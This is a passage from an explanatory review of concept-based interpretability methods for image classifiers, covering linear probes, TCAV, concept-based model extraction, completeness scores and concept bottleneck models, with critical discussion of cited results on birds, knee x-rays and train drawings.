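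If brightness is unrelated to wing colour, the difference between the two groups' average activations is (1, 0), which correctly gives a sensitivity of zero. But that direction is worse at detecting the concept, because neuron 1 alone doesn't reliably distinguish black wings from brightness. The best direction for detecting a concept may therefore be a poor one for measuring its influence. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) compared ways of detecting an animal's sex in a vision network that recognises individual animals. Logistic regression and a support vector machine, two standard ways of fitting a linear probe, did about equally well. The difference in averages did considerably worse, ranking a random animal of one sex above a random animal of the other 77% of the time at its best layer.

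### Which layer to probe

A probe can extract very different information from different layers of a classifier. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* cites an early study by Alain and Bengio, who fitted a linear probe for the label at every layer and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. Concepts need not follow the same pattern, because the last layers may discard a detail such as eye colour when the network can identify the species without it.

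The right layer to probe depends on how easily a small classifier can extract information about the concept, not only on how much the layer contains. In an ordinary network, each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so it can lose information about the picture but never add any. No layer therefore contains more information than the pixels, but the information becomes easier to extract with depth. In *Concept Probing* (2025), De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite accordingly select a layer by how informative its activations are about the concept and how regular they are with respect to it. Their method chooses a layer automatically for each concept, and they tested it on several networks and image collections.

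The most accurate layer may also be the wrong one if the auditor wants to know where the network forms a concept. Many networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so carry earlier results forward. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that a probe can therefore succeed at a layer that merely preserves a concept formed many layers earlier. The paper picks the layer where the average probe score for examples with the concept rises most steeply, provided accuracy there is close to its peak. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* instead uses layer 9, because editing activations there gave the best balance between a strong effect and little damage to the network's performance.

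### Which pictures to use, and how many

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues studied how much data probes need, using eight image classifiers, six image collections and five kinds of probe. For concepts relevant to the network's task, probe accuracy levelled off at around 200 training pictures. With 250 pictures, about 0.8% of the number used to train the network itself, probes reached an average of 97.3% of their best measured accuracy. Probes for irrelevant concepts needed more pictures and still performed much worse, presumably because training does little to preserve information that does not help predict the label.

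Probes were slightly more accurate on larger networks. The researchers built larger and smaller versions of their traffic-sign and train classifiers with similar task accuracy. The largest versions raised probe accuracy by 1.8% on average, and the smallest lowered it by 3.9%.

They also found that probes did not do significantly worse when trained on pictures the network had already trained on. This would help a clinic with few x-rays, but they could test it only on the traffic signs and the trains, where the networks were 98% to 99% accurate on new pictures. Networks that accurate probably produce similar activations for training pictures and new ones, but a network that had memorised its training set might not.

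Wrong concept annotations do more damage. When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues flipped 20% of the training annotations at random, accuracy fell by 9.3% relative to its original level, and it fell much faster once they flipped more than 30%. They then rechecked 11 of the CUB concepts with a field guide, counting a concept as present only if it was visible in the photograph. In this sample, 18.2% of the crowdworkers' annotations were wrong. Training on them lowered accuracy by 13.1%, more than the random errors did, even though slightly fewer annotations were wrong. In 93.4% of the mistakes, the crowdworkers had marked an absent concept as present, and a probe can learn a one-sided error as if it were part of the concept.

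The explanation also depends on the image collection used to produce it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier once with pictures from the ADE20k collection and once with pictures from Pascal. Each time, they fitted a weighted sum of annotated concepts to the classifier's outputs. With ADE20k, the top concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". "Dog" was important for cornfields only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12% of the pictures, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

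The concept activation vectors differed too. For 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the ADE20k vector and the Pascal vector was below 0.1, about what you would expect from two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, although both vectors detected their concept well on their own collection. Many different directions can separate the same two groups, so this does not prove that either probe detected the wrong thing. But TCAV would measure the effect of moving in a different direction for each vector, and an auditor could reach opposite conclusions about the same network. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing with pictures that resemble those the network was trained on.

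### Linear and flexible probes

A linear probe can miss a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way. Suppose two neurons are either both active or both inactive when a bird has black wings, and exactly one is active when it doesn't. The pair determines the concept, but no weighted sum of their activations separates the two groups of birds, though a small neural network with one hidden layer could.

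A flexible probe may learn to recognize the concept itself. A large enough probe could learn to detect black wings directly from pixels, so its success on a hidden layer would show only that the layer kept the necessary information from the image. One reason to use a linear probe is that a neuron in the next layer also starts by computing a weighted sum, so it could use whatever the probe finds without further processing. Training a flexible probe on an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from its own learning.

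De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compared two linear probes, a set of decision trees, a neural network with ten hidden neurons, and a "mapping network" that searches several layers for a small set of useful neurons. The mapping network was significantly more accurate than all the others on seven of the eight classifiers when it had the most training data. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights also did well on average. Preventing the probe from using too many irrelevant activations therefore seems to matter at least as much as making it more flexible.

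Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes matched their intended concepts better when they could detect the concept anywhere in the picture and when training took account of where it appeared. A horse probe trained to locate the horse is less likely to succeed by detecting a field.

### How probes compare with a concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compared linear probes fitted to ordinary networks with bottleneck models. On the bird images, the best probe got 9% of concept values wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Because most concepts are absent from most birds, they also reported the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the concepts that are present and produces few false positives. The probes scored 0.77 and the bottleneck models scored 0.92.

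On the knee x-rays, the root mean square error (the typical size of a mistake) was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the bottlenecks. The correlation between predicted and recorded concepts was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the bottlenecks. Koh and colleagues also tried a "self-explaining" network, which is trained towards a readable internal representation without being given named concepts. Probing it also gave an error of 0.68.

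These results show the advantage of training on the concepts, but the bird figures probably understate what the ordinary network contained. The bird concepts were majority-vote values, which depend only on the species, so looking up the 112 values for the network's predicted species would give a perfect concept list for the roughly 82% of birds it identified correctly. If the wrong species differed from the right one on a fifth of the concepts, the overall error would be about 0.18 × 0.2, or 3.6%, close to the bottlenecks' 3%. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the limits of a linear probe. The same lookup would not work for knees, because two knees with the same grade can have different concept values, and the knee network may well have discarded details that did not affect the grade.

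### Which concepts, and how many

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probing will not reveal unexpected features, because someone must first choose each concept, define it precisely and carefully annotate a set of examples.

Concepts may also be too hard to learn to serve as an explanation. If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets, toilets should be at least as easy for it to learn as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with the concept above the rest. They adjusted the score so that rare and common concepts could be compared. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%. The five concepts that one explanation method ranked as most important for "bathroom" all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door". The median score was 7.6% for the scene concepts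 and 37.5% for the scenes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

They argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the label. Comparing how well concepts and labels can be learned is suggestive, but a classifier can combine several unreliable clues to identify a bathroom more accurately than it can detect any one of them. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the concept classifiers were trained on smaller datasets and, for CUB, on annotations with many errors. A low score for a bird concept may therefore reflect crowdworkers' mistakes as much as the difficulty of learning the concept.

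Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how many concepts people can handle. They asked 125 people recruited online to mark which concepts were present in a picture and predict which of four labels the classifier would choose. With 8 concepts, participants spotted 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per picture. With 32, they spotted 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. The explanation's prediction, when calculated from their marks, matched the classifier's answer 63% to 65% of the time, whatever the number of concepts. Participants who instead saw ten example pictures for each label correctly predicted the classifier's choice 60% of the time and took 11.6 seconds.

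When participants were offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts and told how often each matched the classifier, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. The researchers propose a limit of 32. They base this mainly on these preferences, and most participants knew little about machine learning, so a developer looking for a fault might accept more. Even so, participants missed more concepts at 16 than at 8. The usual CUB list has 112 concepts, far more than the proposed limit.

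### Whether the network uses the concept

Even an accurate probe may detect a concept that the later layers do not use. For example, it may detect black wings only because they correlate with a long beak, which the network uses.

The clearest examples come from artificial pictures, where researchers know which concepts matter. In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite studied a classifier that detects "type A" trains in drawings. A type A train is either a war train or an empty train, and any train with both a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train. The definition doesn't mention "mixed train", yet the 20 neurons most sensitive to that concept individually predicted it with an average accuracy of about 84%. This is probably because trains with a passenger car, a freight wagon and an empty wagon count as mixed, and passenger cars matter for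 type A.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite edit a network's activations to test whether a concept affects its output. They compare each neuron's activations on pictures with and without the concept, and select the neurons whose two distributions hardly overlap. To insert the concept into the activations for a new picture, they set each selected neuron to its median activation for pictures that have the concept, and to remove it, they use the median for pictures that lack it. The rest of the network then computes the output as usual.

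If the network uses reinforced cars as the definition requires, inserting one into a train should change the output to type A when the train has only a passenger car, but not when it has no passenger car, unless the train qualifies in some other way. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran both kinds of test for four relevant concepts, inserting and removing each. They edited between 11 and 21 of the network's roughly two million neurons, and the output was as expected for 91% to 100% of the pictures. Sixty annotated pictures were enough for a success rate above 90%.

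The selection step makes the percentages somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose how many neurons to edit by checking which number produced the expected outputs on a separate set of pictures. That search could favour neurons that represent "type A" itself. The tests in which the output should stay the same partly guard against this, because a neuron that simply pushed the output towards type A would wrongly change the output for trains without a passenger car.

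Combining edits with probes can test how two concepts are related inside the network. When de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite inserted "empty train" into pictures of trains with passenger cars, a probe for passenger cars switched from present to absent in 95.6% of cases. When they inserted a passenger car into empty trains, the probe for "empty train" switched in only 2%. They conclude that the network learned that empty trains have no passenger cars, but not that a passenger car means the train isn't empty. The position of the neurons might also explain the difference, because an edit affects only later layers and cannot change a probe that relies on earlier activations.

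The researchers also tested the method on photographs. A standard classifier's accuracy on Rhodesian ridgebacks, a dog breed, fell from 70% to 36% when they covered the dogs' faces. Inserting the concept "Rhodesian ridgeback face" by editing 109 neurons raised it to 64%. But all 98 example pictures for this concept showed ridgebacks, so these neurons may represent the whole breed rather than its face. Making the same edit on pictures of other breeds, and on ridgebacks with their faces visible but their bodies covered, would help to show which they represent.

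## Explaining a trained network's predictions from probed concepts

An auditor with a probe for each concept can fit a small, readable label predictor to predict the network's answers from the probes' outputs. How well the probes and label predictor together explain the network depends first on their fidelity, the share of new pictures on which they give the same answer as the network.

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, turned this into a general procedure, concept-based model extraction. They call a network "concept-decomposable" if a concept predictor followed by a label predictor approximates it well, and they test for this by trying to build the two predictors.

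The procedure uses the network's training images and needs concept annotations for only some of them. It trains a separate probe for every concept at every layer, so ten layers and 112 concepts would take 1,120 probes. For each concept, it keeps the probe from the layer with the lowest error. It then runs these probes on all the training images and fits a decision tree or a logistic regression that predicts the network's label from the concept values. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the shape is a heart, while a logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the concepts for each label. Both are readable in principle, although a regression from 112 concepts to 200 bird species has 22,400 weights.

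Kazhdan and colleagues first tried the procedure on dSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn images that each show a square, an ellipse or a heart in one of six sizes, at varying positions and angles. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name which of the 18 combinations of shape and size was shown. Both classified every test image correctly. With concept annotations for just 100 images, the extracted models matched the first network's predictions on 100% of test images and the second's on 99.3%. The probes predicted the concepts each task required accurately and the others poorly, and the decision tree for the shape network used only shape.

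These are easy cases, because the labels are concepts or pairs of concepts, and the layers next to the output have to contain them. The comparison with an older method, Net2Vec, is also hard to interpret, because Net2Vec matched the shape network's predictions on only 24.5% of images. Guessing among three equally common shapes would match 33%, so something probably went wrong with Net2Vec.

The bird photographs were much harder. The network named 82.7% of the test birds correctly. The extracted model, built with concept annotations for 15 photographs per species, matched the network's answer for 74.4% of them and was correct for 70.8%.

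### What a fidelity of 74% can mean

An auditor often wants an explanation most when the network is wrong, and overall fidelity is a poor guide to those cases. The extracted model and the network can agree on a correct answer for at most 70.8% of the birds, so the rest of their agreement, on at least 3.6% of the birds, must be on wrong answers. The network misidentifies about 17.3% of the birds, and the possible overlaps imply that the extracted model reproduces between a fifth and three fifths of those mistakes. Narrowing this range would require measuring fidelity separately on the birds that the network misidentifies.

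Agreement on the other birds may be unrelated to how the network works, because two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree. Kazhdan and colleagues also tested a concept bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues had trained separately for the same task. It agreed with the network on 77.5% of the birds, more than the model extracted from the network's own activations did.

A model's fidelity to a network can also differ from its accuracy. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear model that closely matched a neural network's predictions of medical insurance costs but underperformed at predicting the actual costs. A very accurate model can also be a poor explanation of a network. A model that named 96.4% of the birds correctly could agree with Kazhdan and colleagues' network on at most 86.3% of them, because it would correctly name most of the birds that the network gets wrong.

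### How errors in separate concepts add up

Suppose a shape probe and a size probe are each right for 90% of the dSprites images. If they are wrong on different images, both are right for 80%. When the label is the combination of shape and size, a label predictor that treats the probes' outputs as correct can then be right for at most 80% of the images. The limit would be 81% if the errors were independent and 90% if both probes were wrong on the same images, although the average concept accuracy is 90% in all three cases.

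A label predictor fitted to the probes' outputs can sometimes exceed this limit by learning to correct their consistent mistakes. For example, if a probe always confused squares with hearts, the label predictor could swap them back.

With many concepts, a few errors per picture are almost unavoidable. If 112 probes were each 97% accurate and made their errors independently, only about 3% of birds would have every concept right. Concept bottleneck models with roughly that concept accuracy still identify the species of about three quarters of the birds. Part of the reason is that errors cluster in difficult photographs. Most species also differ in many concepts, so the right species can remain the best match after a few mistakes.

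Kazhdan and colleagues propose reporting the share of images with at least m mispredicted concepts, for every value of m. Their bird probes mispredicted four or more concepts in 25% of the test photographs. This measure distinguishes a model that makes one mistake on every photograph from one that makes dozens on a few, but it counts every concept equally unless someone specifies which ones matter.

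### Does the bird network use something besides the concepts?

Kazhdan and colleagues treat the separately trained bottleneck as an upper bound on what anyone can achieve with concept information learned from the photographs. The bottleneck identified 75.7% of the birds and the ordinary network 82.7%. They conclude that the network must rely on other information, and that this is why no concept-based model can reproduce it.

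They also fitted a logistic regression to the annotated concept values, and it classified 96.4% of the birds correctly. With only the 32 concepts that had the largest weights, accuracy was still above 96%. When they replaced the probes' values for these 32 concepts with the annotated ones and refitted the label predictor, its accuracy rose to the same level. The bottleneck improved in the same way. They infer that the network could gain up to 14 percentage points in accuracy by learning these concepts properly, and that the obstacle is the data rather than the network's design.

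The network may well use other cues, such as the background, but this evidence does not show that it does. The bottleneck is one model trained in one way, and a better concept predictor might outperform it. The probes' average F1 score was 86%, compared with 92% for the bottleneck, so they missed concept information that the photographs contain. Even a network that relied entirely on the 112 concepts could outperform a model built from the probes' yes-or-no answers, because its activations can record that a beak is slightly hooked or that a wing is probably black.

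The annotations are a bigger problem. Kazhdan and colleagues used the majority-vote values, so the 96.4% shows mainly that each species has its own list of values. Unsurprisingly, 32 of the concepts are enough to tell most of these lists apart. On the crowdworkers' records for individual photographs, Saralajew and colleagues' best predictor reached only 37.5%. Replacing a probe's answer with a voted value gives the label predictor information about the species even when the property isn't visible in the picture, so the 14 points are not a good estimate of what the network would gain from recognising concepts better.

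With voted values, every species classifier is concept-decomposable. One can reproduce its predictions perfectly by looking up the 112 values for the species it predicts, then looking up the species that has those values. This would also work for a network that used only the background. The low fidelity must therefore come from the particular probes and label predictor, and even a fidelity of 100% would not have shown that the network uses plumage. A more direct test would change the background, leave the bird untouched, and check whether the prediction changes.

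### The completeness score

In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed a score for how much of a network's accuracy a set of concepts can recover. They split the network f at a hidden layer, so that f(x) = h(Φ(x)), where Φ(x) is the list of activations at that layer and h is the remaining layers. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations. To score a concept in each patch of an image, they multiply the patch's activations by the weights of the concept's direction, add up the products, and set small totals to zero. The rescaled scores form a list v(x).

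A function g then converts the concept scores back into a full set of activations, and the network's own remaining layers turn these into a label. The completeness score is

η = (A_concepts − a) / (A_network − a),

where A_concepts is the accuracy of h(g(v(x))) with the best possible g, A_network is the accuracy of the original network, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means that the concepts do no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they recover all of the network's accuracy. In practice, Yeh and colleagues use a small neural network with 500 hidden units as g.

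For Kazhdan and colleagues' bird results, where random guessing among 200 species is right 0.5% of the time, the completeness score would be (0.708 − 0.005) / (0.827 − 0.005), or about 0.86. This is not a true completeness score, because the two methods differ. Kazhdan and colleagues take yes-or-no concept values from several layers and fit a new label predictor to the network's predictions, whereas Yeh and colleagues take graded scores from one layer and send them back through the original network.

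The completeness score rests on the assumption that the concept scores of a complete set are sufficient to predict the network's output. However, the formula counts how often predictions made from the concepts match the true label, not the network's output. If a network classifies 80% of pictures correctly and a model using the concepts classifies a partly different 80% correctly, the completeness score is 1, but the two may agree on only 60% of the pictures.

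Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, replace the true label with the network's own prediction for this reason. They argue that if the question is how an applicant's profession influences a lender's model, it doesn't matter whether the applicant repaid the loan. They also prove that, for one yes-or-no concept and two possible outputs, the main term of the score can be computed without training g. Suppose half the photographs show black wings, and the network answers "crow" for 80% of those and for 10% of the others. The best rule predicts "crow" exactly when the wings are black, and it matches the network 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85% of the time.

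They describe completeness as a measure of whether a concept is sufficient for the output, and TCAV, the sensitivity test based on concept directions, as closer to a measure of whether it is necessary. In the crow example, 80% of the black-winged birds get the answer "crow", and about 89% of the birds that get this answer have black wings. Their proof of the link with TCAV applies only to the last layer and a modified version of the TCAV score.

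Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, and leaving out one concept can greatly lower its score. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that answers "yes" when an odd number of m concepts are present, where each concept is independently present with probability 1/2. Anyone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the answer, so the score is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much a concept adds to the score over every order in which the concepts could be added. In this example, each concept gets 1/m, regardless of which was added last.

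Their method can also search for directions that maximise completeness, without concept annotations. They tested it on artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, where only five kinds affected the labels. The method found five directions, and people who saw the image patches closest to each direction identified all five relevant shapes. With ACE, an earlier method that clusters pieces of images, people identified three. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the method found 53 distinct concepts. One that looked like grass was important for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

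For a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Since the network's accuracy was 90% and chance was 50%, this means that predictions from the four concepts were about 89% accurate. When Yeh and colleagues added phrases typical of the most negative concept to the test reviews, the network's average score fell from 0.52 to 0.10. This is evidence that the concept affects the output as well as predicting it.

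Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) suggest in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that users whose chosen concepts score too low should try annotating more concepts. But a low score does not show which concepts to add, and it may also result from poor probes for the existing ones.

### When the label predictor makes up for bad concepts

Because the completeness score uses the best possible g, it can be high even when the explanation is poor. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) tested whether the score gets worse when an explanation does. They took a network that recognises about a hundred kinds of object and used the weights of its last layer as a "perfect" explanation, since the layer computes with exactly these weights. They then replaced both the concept directions and their importance weights with random numbers. The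 fitted g reproduced the network's top answer for 97.6% of pictures with the random concepts, but only 9.0% with the perfect explanation.

The 9.0% probably reflects a failure to train g well, since the perfect explanation contains everything needed for the output. The 97.6% is more worrying, because better training would not lower it. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains how random concepts can do so well. If a layer has 2,000 neurons whose activations vary in only 100 independent ways, 100 random weighted sums of the activations are normally enough to solve for all 2,000, just as 100 independent equations determine 100 unknowns. A label predictor can therefore compute from these sums whatever the network's last layer computed from the activations. On a collection of photographs with 100 classes, random concepts gave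 nearly the same label accuracy as the same number of concepts from published methods.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose checking concept scores by applying a fixed rule to them. They used drawings of objects classified by a known rule based on shape, colour and texture. They trained probes on abstract patterns that shared these concepts but looked quite different from the drawings. The probes were 98% accurate on such patterns and 77% accurate on the drawings. A label predictor fitted to the probes' outputs still classified every drawing correctly, but replacing it with the correct rule reduced accuracy to 21%. The fitted predictor had compensated for the probes' errors, so its weight on "striped" could not be read as the importance of stripes.

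Kumar and Ahuja's remedy is to remove the fitted part. They weight each concept score by the importance the explanation assigns to it, add up the weighted scores, and compare the result with the network's output for all classes. None of the seven concept-discovery methods they tested this way came close to reproducing the network's output. One of them, ICE, matched the network's top answer for 98.9% of pictures, but on average it put 63% of the probability on the wrong classes. Measuring fidelity by the top answer alone would have missed this. However, their measure works only at a network's last layer, where the network computes only a weighted sum.

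### Deriving the output from a knowledge base

A rule written by people also has the advantage that it cannot adapt to a bad probe. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite base their method on such rules in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies Towards Explainable AI* (2021). They use an ontology, which is a set of axioms (formal statements) about how concepts are related. The probes supply facts about one picture, and a program searches for a way to derive the network's output from those facts and the axioms.

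They tested this on drawings of trains, with three networks that each recognise one type of train about 99% of the time. Under the axioms, passenger trains and long freight trains are type B, and a long freight train is any train that is both long and a freight train. For one drawing that the network classified as type B, the probes detected a long train and a freight train, but not a passenger train. The program could therefore conclude that the train was a long freight train, and so type B. The two facts and two axioms form a "justification", which is minimal because the conclusion needs all four. A drawing can have several justifications, for instance if the train qualifies as type B in two ways.

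De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite generated justifications for 1,000 drawings per network. All of a drawing's justifications were correct for 85.5% of type A drawings, 94.2% of type B and 90.6% of type C. Most of the other drawings had both correct and incorrect justifications. The program found no justification for 3% of the type B drawings, but it found at least one for almost all the type A and C drawings. A justification counted as correct if its facts were true of the drawing, even if the network had reached its answer in a different way. The researchers compare the justifications to the reasons people come up with when asked to explain a choice they have already made.

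The axioms have to be adequate for the task. If the ontology lacked the rule about long freight trains, the derivation above would fail even though both probes were right. If it contained a false rule, the program could justify a wrong answer. For the trains, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite wrote an ontology that matches the definitions behind the labels, so their results show how the method performs with nearly ideal axioms. No comparable set of axioms defines the 200 bird species. Lee and colleagues note that many tasks have no knowledge base, and describe a method by Ferreira and others that learns the rules from the detected concepts instead. But learned rules can again adapt to the probes' mistakes.

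If the network classifies a train as type B but this can't be derived from what accurate probes detect, the network has probably departed from the definition of type B. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite mention abductive reasoning as a possible next step, in which a program looks for the fewest extra facts that would make the output follow. These facts might point to a concept that the network had mistakenly detected. Their own test could provide little evidence about this, because all the drawings belonged to the type in question and the networks were almost always right.

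### Finding the neurons that guarantee a prediction

Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, also look for a minimal set that guarantees the output, but their set consists of neurons. They call whatever makes a neuron active a "concept", whether or not anyone has a name for it. This avoids an incomplete list, because all the neurons in a layer together determine the output.

Their method works on the layer just before the last, provided that every activation there lies between 0 and 1 and that the last layer computes only weighted sums. It fixes some neurons at their values for a given picture and lets the others take any value from 0 to 1. The fixed set is sufficient if the predicted class still beats every rival in the worst case. For a rival class k, the worst-case lead is

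Γ_k(S) = δ_k + Σ_{q in S} z_q Δ_q + Σ_{q not in S} min(0, Δ_q).

Here S is the set of fixed neurons and z_q is the activation of neuron q. Δ_q is that neuron's weight for the predicted class minus its weight for the rival, and δ_k is the predicted class's constant minus the rival's.

Suppose a network with three neurons predicts "cat" over "dog". The activations are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the weight differences are 4, 1 and −2, and the constant difference is −1. The lead of "cat" over "dog" is −1 + 3.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 2.7. If only the first neuron is fixed, the worst case has the second at 0 and the third at 1, which gives −1 + 3.6 + 0 − 2 = 0.6. The prediction is still "cat", so the first neuron is sufficient by itself. Fixing only the other two gives a worst case of −0.9, so they don't guarantee "cat".

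The method starts with all the neurons fixed and releases them one at a time, as long as the predicted class still scores higher than every other class. The result can depend on the order, so one prediction may have several minimal explanations. To show a user what the neurons left fixed respond to, the method traces their contributions back to the pixels and draws a heatmap.

On a task with cats, dogs and birds, the layer had 512 neurons. The most careful rule for choosing which neuron to release left an average of 354 in the explanation, and releasing them in a fixed order left 434. So even a minimal explanation may contain more than two thirds of the layer. One likely reason is that the worst case includes combinations of activations that no photograph would produce. Hoarau and colleagues also replaced the trained network's last two layers with a single new one to meet the method's conditions,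 so the guarantee applies to the modified network.

The guarantee is much stronger than a high fidelity score because it holds for a particular prediction and doesn't rely on a fitted model that might behave differently from the network. But the user gets only a heatmap, and describing in words what the neurons respond to would again require probes and a list of concepts.

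## Training a network to predict through annotated concepts

A developer who trains her own network can train it to use the right concepts. Koh and colleagues' method for doing this, the concept bottleneck model, works with most image classifiers.

The developer resizes one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one neuron per concept. The network up to and including this layer becomes the concept predictor g, and the rest becomes the label predictor f. An ordinary network trains on a single loss, a number that grows as the predicted label gets further from the true one. The developer adds a similar loss for each concept neuron. She needs the concept annotations only for training, because the finished model predicts the concepts itself.

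For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues started from ResNet-18, a standard image network pretrained on everyday photographs. They gave it 10 concept neurons, which feed into a small three-layer network. For the birds, they used Inception-v3, another standard network, with 112 concept neurons and a single weighted sum of their outputs for each species.

One neuron per concept works for yes-or-no properties and severity scores. *Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) adapted the layer to concepts with several possible values, such as square, ellipse and heart. Each concept gets a group of neurons whose scores add up to 1, so square and heart can't both score close to 1. The paper also found that the method needs many annotations. On two datasets of computer-drawn shapes, average concept accuracy rose above 60% only when almost 40% of the training images had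 concept annotations.

### Three ways to train the two parts

L_Y is the label loss and L_C is the loss on one concept. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, each of which sums its losses over all training images.

Independent training fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor g minimises Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j), where j runs over the concepts, and the label predictor f minimises L_Y(f(c), y). During training, f receives only the concept values that annotators recorded. At test time, it receives g's predictions instead.

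Sequential training fits g in the same way and then freezes it. The label predictor f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so it learns from the concepts g predicts, including the wrong ones. If g often confuses red bellies with reddish-brown ones, f can learn to give those scores less weight.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j).

Here the label loss also changes g. The weight λ sets the trade-off between label accuracy and matching the annotations. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with one narrow layer, whose neurons need not correspond to any concept. As λ grows, the result approaches that of sequential training.

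Koh and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the one with the best label accuracy among those that preserved high concept accuracy, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. Because λ multiplies the loss of every concept, the 112 bird concepts together have a weight of 1.12, close to the label's weight of 1, while the ten knee concepts together have a weight of 10. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of concepts and how the losses are added up.

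Independent training ties the weights in f most closely to what the concepts mean to people. But f trains on clean values and then has to work with noisy ones, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains. The paper calls sequential training a compromise, since it removes this mismatch and still trains g without the label loss. But Knab and colleagues point out that users of a sequential model may not know what scores g normally produces, so their corrections may have unexpected effects.

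The obvious argument for joint training is accuracy. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) add two others in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. First, annotations contain mistakes, and a model that has to match them exactly will learn those mistakes. Second, the meaning of some concepts depends on the task. An insurer and a scrap dealer may differ on what counts as "damaged", and the label loss can move the concept towards the meaning that suits the task.

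### How accurate the first models were

Koh and colleagues compared the three schemes with a standard network of the same design, trained without the concept loss. The knee figures below are root mean square errors. The grades run from 0 to 3, and the knee concepts are on a standardised scale.

| Training scheme | Birds, wrong species | Birds, wrong concept values | Knees, error in grade | Knees, error in concepts |
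|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 | – |

The sequential and joint bottlenecks graded knees slightly more accurately than the standard network. The independent bottleneck's result varied too much between training runs to tell whether it was better or worse than the standard network. Every bottleneck classified birds less accurately than the standard network, but joint training closed most of the gap.

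Removing the narrow layer from the standard network changed its errors very little (17.3% and 0.443), so the layer was not what limited its performance. Koh and colleagues also trained a "multitask" network, which predicts the concepts alongside the label. It had the lowest bird error, 16.2%, but its label doesn't depend on its concept outputs, so overwriting one of them would not change the label.

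Joint training also gave the lowest concept error on the bird dataset. This may reflect better species recognition, because each species has fixed concept values set by majority vote. A network that gets better at recognising species also gets better at predicting those values, whether or not it uses the right part of the bird. On the knee dataset, where the label does not fix the concept values, joint training made the concept predictions slightly worse.

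The voted values also determine the species, so the 24% error of the independent bottleneck can't be due to missing concepts. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez fed the voted values directly into label predictors from their own jointly trained bird models, the predictors identified at least 98% of the birds correctly. If Koh and colleagues' label predictor was about as good, nearly all of its mistakes came from mispredicted concepts. Their bird experiment is a good test of how well a network can predict 112 voted values, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when the list of concepts is incomplete.

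### Correcting a predicted concept

Koh and colleagues tested interventions with a program that stands in for the person and replaces predicted concept values with the recorded ones.

This is simple for the knees, because f takes severity scores as input and the program can copy the recorded score. Koh and colleagues chose which concepts to correct first by replacing each one separately on a validation set and ranking them by how much this improved the grades. They used the same order for every test x-ray. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

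The independent bottleneck had slightly higher error than the others before any correction, but the lowest error after all ten concepts were corrected. It did best after correction because its label predictor had learned from recorded values, which are exactly what it receives once all ten are corrected. The other label predictors had learned from the scores that g produces, which have a different distribution.

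Corrections can also make predictions worse. Koh and colleagues trained a joint model for the knees with λ = 0.01 instead of 1. Its concept neurons matched the recorded concepts less well, and replacing their outputs with the true values made the grades slightly worse. The label predictor had learned to use the values g produced, and a radiologist's correct values did not match them.

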